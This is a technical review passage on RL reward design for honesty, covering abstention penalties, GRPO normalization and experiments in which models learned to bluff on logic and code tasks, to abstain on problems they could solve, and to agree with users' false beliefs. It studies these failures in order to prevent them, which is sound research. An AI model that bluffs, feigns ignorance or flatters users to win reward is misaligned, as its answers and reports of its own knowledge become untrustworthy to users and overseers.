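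During training, abstention rose in groups that contained only wrong answers and abstentions, and fell in groups with at least one right answer. Wei and colleagues call the second kind "anti-abstention" groups, which isn't quite accurate, because these groups can still reinforce abstention. For example, with a penalty of 1 for wrong answers, each abstention in a group with one right answer, three wrong ones and four abstentions has a mean-centered advantage of +0.25.

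### Bluffing on logic and code

Bottman and Oblomkov tested the threshold in a wider setting, where one response earns a fixed payoff b whether or not it is true, and an honest attempt earns r only if a checker accepts it. If the attempt succeeds with probability p, it earns p × r on average, so honesty should survive when p × r/b is greater than 1. They used three tasks:

- **Logic.** The model decides whether a goal follows from given facts and rules in Datalog, a simple logic language. Claiming "derivable" pays b even without a valid proof. Claiming "underivable" pays r if the model correctly lists everything that does follow.
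- **Code.** The model decides whether a Python function is correct. Answering "correct" always pays b. Answering "buggy" pays r if the model gives an input on which the function really fails.
- **Mathematics.** The model answers a GSM8K problem or abstains, with the rewards 1, 0 and −L.

In the first two tasks, the fixed payoff encourages bluffing, such as calling a buggy program correct. In the third, it encourages false claims of ignorance. Adding L to every mathematics reward gives b = L and r = 1 + L. Setting p × r/b to 1 then gives L = p/(1 − p) again.

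The models had 1.5 to 3.8 billion parameters and trained with GRPO in groups of eight, without the division by the standard deviation. A run survived if the model still gave the honest response at least 60% of the time at the end, and collapsed if it did so at most 20% of the time:

| Starting model | p | Ratio p × r/b at which every run collapsed | Ratio at which every run survived |
|---|---|---|---|
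| Logic, proofs two levels deep | 0.77 | 0.80 | 0.95 |
| The same after extra training | 0.86 | 0.60 | 1.10 |
| Logic, proofs three levels deep | 0.66 | 0.80 | 1.07 |
| The same after extra training | 0.77 | none found | 1.07 |
| Code, Qwen2.5-Coder | 0.735 | 0.95 | 2.00 |
| Code, Phi-3.5-mini | 0.708 | 0.95 | 2.00 |
| Mathematics with abstention | 0.701 | 0.78 | 0.94 |

No run above 1 collapsed. The formula has no fitted constant, so this is good evidence that it gives a safe ratio. The point of collapse is known less precisely, particularly for code, where the gap between the two columns is wide and each run had only one random seed.

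### The checker and the lottery

Some runs survived slightly below 1 because p rose during training. To test this explanation, Bottman and Oblomkov replaced the checker with random rewards for honest attempts, given with probability equal to the starting model's success rate. The average reward was the same at first, but better attempts were no longer more likely to be rewarded.

On the two-level logic task at a ratio of 0.95, all four runs with the checker recovered from an early fall and ended 68% to 85% honest, while all four lottery runs collapsed. With the checker, p rose from 0.77 to about 0.87, which brought the ratio above 1. Bottman and Oblomkov call this a race because the attempts have to improve before bluffs replace them. Once nearly every sample is a bluff, the groups become uniform and the model has no attempts left to improve.

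Before running the three-level task at 0.92, they also recorded their race model's prediction that each run with the checker had a 4% to 13% chance of surviving and that every lottery run would collapse. None of the three checker runs survived, but they ended 20% to 47% honest, while the lottery runs ended at 0.2% or less.

The race suggests starting with a generous reward and reducing it once the model has improved. The model for the three-level task was first trained with a reward given only for valid proofs and lists. It then stayed at least 67% honest at the reward values where it had failed without that earlier training.

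### The early dip and the ceiling

Runs just above 1 often became less honest before they recovered. In the code task, "correct" is the right answer for half of the programs, and training on those programs also makes "correct" more likely on buggy ones. Bottman and Oblomkov derive a condition for honesty to rise at a given step that includes this spillover:

p × r/b > 1 + κ, where κ = s × (Wₒ × c)/(Wₜ × b)

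In this condition, p gives more weight to prompts on which the model's answers still vary. The coupling s measures how strongly an update on a correct program affects the verdict on a buggy one, relative to an update on another buggy program. The difference in reward between right and wrong verdicts on correct programs is c. The weights Wₒ and Wₜ measure how much the model's verdicts vary on correct and buggy programs, respectively. A program adds 0.25 to the weight for its group if the model is equally likely to give either verdict, and nothing if the verdict is always the same.

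The measured couplings were between 0.89 and 1.03, so the spillover was almost as strong as the direct effect. But as the model learns to answer "correct" consistently for correct programs, the sampled answers in each of their groups become the same and κ shrinks. This weakens the push toward bluffing, and honesty can recover. On the two-level logic task, runs at ratios of 1.07 and 1.25 fell from 99% honest to between 84% and 94%, then climbed back. On code at 1.25, the Qwen model's detection of buggy programs fell from 66% to 0% and had recovered only to 39% by step 100.

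Leaving correct programs out of training removed the dip. The model caught 92% of buggy programs by step 10 and all of them by step 20, but by step 30 it also called every correct program buggy.

Rewarding honest attempts too heavily has the same side effect. Bottman and Oblomkov predicted from the measured couplings that above a ratio of about 2.2, the push from buggy programs would make the models reject correct ones. At a ratio of 2, the two code models accepted 79% and 78% of correct programs, about as many as before training. At a ratio of 3, they accepted only 45% and 52%.

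### What collapsed models still represent

Bottman and Oblomkov used a linear probe, a simple classifier applied to the model's internal activity, to test whether a collapsed model could still tell the two cases apart. They fitted the probe before reinforcement learning on the two-level logic task and then left it unchanged.

In the ten collapsed models, the probe still scored a randomly chosen derivable problem above an underivable one 92% to 99% of the time. But the scores of underivable problems had risen, so the probe's original cutoff classified 55% to 98% of them as derivable. The models still represented the difference, but their answers no longer reflected it. "Bluffing" is therefore a reasonable description on that task, but Bottman and Oblomkov did not run the probe on code or abstention.

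### Abstaining on problems the model can solve

In the mathematics task, the starting model solved 70.1% of the problems it answered, so the threshold penalty was 2.34. In two runs at a quarter of this penalty, the trained models abstained on 1% and 3% of problems. At 1.25 times the threshold, the model still answered 94% of problems because its accuracy rose above the required 75% within 40 steps.

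At four times the threshold, both runs ended with the model abstaining on at least 99% of problems, including every problem it had solved in all eight attempts before training. If its true success rate on such a problem is 95%, answering earns 0.95 − 0.05 × 9.36 = +0.48 on average and abstaining earns 0, so the reward for that problem favors answering. Updates from harder problems seem to have spread abstention to the easy ones, as in the code task. Once the model abstains in all eight samples, every reward is 0, so the rewards no longer favor answering.

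Che, Yuan and colleagues (2026) tested this spread directly in *Abstention as an Action Can Kill Both the Reward Gradient*. They trained a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model on a mix of easy and hard trivia questions, scored so that answering every question lost points overall. The first token of each response was a choice between answering and refusing, and they did not divide the advantages by the standard deviation. On 500 easy questions, the median probability of answering fell from nearly 100% to under 1% within ten steps. When forced to answer, the model still got 94% to 97% right.

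In a control run without the reward signal from the hard questions, the model kept answering the easy ones, so the hard questions caused the collapse.

A KL penalty doesn't prevent it. Let a be the probability of answering, v its log-odds log(a/(1 − a)), and v₀ the reference model's log-odds. The penalty's gradient with respect to v is:

a(1 − a) × (v − v₀)

The gradient of the average reward and the pull back toward the reference model both contain the factor a(1 − a), where a is the probability that the model answers, so both vanish as the model stops answering. If the reference model answers 88% of the time, the pull is 0.50 when the trained model answers half the time. When the trained model answers only 0.1% of the time, the pull is 0.009, even though the model is much further from the reference. In one run with a 7-billion-parameter model, the probability of answering stayed near 0.01%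 for about 6,000 steps before it recovered.

### How normalization moves the threshold

These thresholds assume mean-centered advantages. Dividing the advantages by the standard deviation never changes which response in a group gets the higher advantage, but it changes each group's weight, which can move the threshold.

In a group of two samples, one an answer and the other "I don't know", the mean-centered advantages are ±0.5 if the answer is right and ±L/2 if it is wrong, where L is the penalty for a wrong answer. A larger penalty therefore gives each wrong answer more weight in training. Dividing by the standard deviation turns both pairs into ±1, which removes L. Training then favors answering whenever p, the probability that the answer is right, is above 50%, whatever the penalty.

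The same happens in larger groups once answers become rare. If seven of eight samples abstain, the remaining answer gets an advantage of +2.65 if it is right and −2.65 if it is wrong. Che and colleagues show that every penalty then acts like a penalty of 1. A penalty of 4.5 should make the model abstain below 82% confidence, but it instead encourages answering whenever confidence is above 50%. With a penalty below 1, the threshold rises to 50%. Dynamic sampling doesn't help, since it leaves the advantages in mixed groups unchanged. TruthRL avoids this distortion because its penalty was already 1.

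When attempts are common, the shift depends on how success rates vary between prompts. Suppose a bluff in the logic task earns a reward of 0.60 and a valid attempt earns 0.62. In a group with seven valid attempts and one bluff, subtracting the mean gives the bluff an advantage of only −0.0175, but dividing by the group's standard deviation makes it −2.65. The model succeeds almost every time on some prompts, and in their groups the division gives these small reward differences as much weight as large ones.

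Bottman and Oblomkov calculated the effect from 16 samples on each of 1,000 problems. With mean-centering, the balance between bluffing and honest attempts tipped at a ratio p × r/b of 0.97 to 1.00. With the division, it tipped at 0.77, the point where r equals b. The division favors honesty in this example because the fixed payoff goes to the bluff. It would favor guessing if the fixed payoff went to "I don't know" and the penalty were large. They did not train any models with the division, so how large the shift would be in a real run is unknown.

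### Rewards that favor agreement

Sycophancy, which here means agreeing with a user's false belief, is another kind of dishonesty that a reward can encourage. Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, added incorrect hints, such as "I think the answer is X but I'm really not sure", to factual questions. They generated 64 agreeing and 64 correcting responses to each prompt and scored them with public reward models. On roughly 30% to 40% of the prompts, the agreeing responses had the higher average score.

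They prove that under weak optimization, the sign of this gap determines whether agreement becomes more or less common. To test this, they sampled several responses to each prompt from a model and kept the one the reward model scored highest. As the number of samples grew, the selected responses agreed with the user more often on prompts where the reward favored agreement, and less often on the others. This test doesn't train a model, and none of their experiments used GRPO. They also found that a model was more sycophantic after PPO training than before.

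The effect of normalization on sycophancy therefore has to be inferred from the formula. If every group splits evenly between agreeing and correcting answers, mean-centering alone gives one prompt where correction scores 0.8 higher as much weight as 80 prompts where agreement scores 0.01 higher. Dividing by each group's standard deviation makes every prompt count equally. This would increase sycophancy if the gaps favoring agreement tend to be smaller than those favoring correction, and reduce it if they tend to be larger.

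Shapira and colleagues propose subtracting a penalty from the reward of any answer that agrees with a false belief, but don't train a model with it. Training against sycophancy can also overcorrect. Bottman and Oblomkov cite an experiment in which it raised the share of true statements that a model called false from 38.5% to 51.5%.

### Setting and checking an abstention reward

Before training, the trainer should sample eight responses to each of several hundred questions, with "I don't know" allowed, and record how often the model abstains and how often its answers are right. If it abstains in 1% of samples, only 7.7% of the groups of eight contain an abstention. If the rate is well below 1% on questions the model can't answer, the trainer should start with a short supervised stage, preferably with a smaller share of abstentions than the 30% that Jha and colleagues used.

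The desired confidence t sets the target penalty, L = t/(1 − t). The trainer then has to check whether the model is accurate enough to keep answering at that penalty. A target of 90% requires a penalty of 9, but a model that is right 70% of the time may stop answering at any penalty well above 2.3. It is safer to start below that threshold and raise the penalty as accuracy improves. Bottman and Oblomkov tested this kind of schedule only on the logic task. They also describe two similar methods for abstention. KARL separates exploration from the stage that calibrates abstention, because a fixed three-way reward had made the model abstain too much early on and keep doing so. AWA-RL adjusts the abstention reward during training.

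Mean-centered advantages keep the penalty at its intended strength. TIAR, another method that Bottman and Oblomkov describe, still divides by the group's standard deviation but adds the abstention reward to the advantage afterwards, so the reward doesn't affect the group's mean or standard deviation.

The average reward is a poor measure of progress during the run because it can rise as the model stops answering. In the mathematics task at four times the threshold, answering everything would earn about −2.1 per problem at the starting accuracy, while abstaining on everything earns 0. More useful measures are the share of groups in which every sample abstains and the abstention rate on held-out questions that the model solved in all eight attempts before training. If the model abstains on none of 300 such questions, the true rate is probably below 1%. If the rate starts to rise, the trainer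 should lower the penalty while the groups still contain some answers. Testing the same questions without the "I don't know" option then shows whether the model has lost the knowledge or only stopped using it.

Che and colleagues avoid the problem by taking abstention out of training. Their model always answers, and a confidence estimate c between 0 and 1 accompanies each answer. With Y equal to 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, the reward is:

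2 × Y + 1 − (Y − c)²

The software withholds low-confidence answers only when the model is in use. The squared term rewards accurate confidence, but on its own it would also reward getting worse at hard questions. A model that is right 30% of the time and reports 0.3 earns 0.79 on average from that term, while one that is always wrong and reports 0 earns 1. Adding 2 × Y changes these averages to 1.39 and 1, so the more accurate model earns more.

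With this reward, the 1.5-billion-parameter model's accuracy rose from 43% to 69%, and the share of questions it would answer rose from 47% to about 80%. A linear probe supplied the confidence estimates in these runs, so the method still needs testing with models that state their confidence in words.
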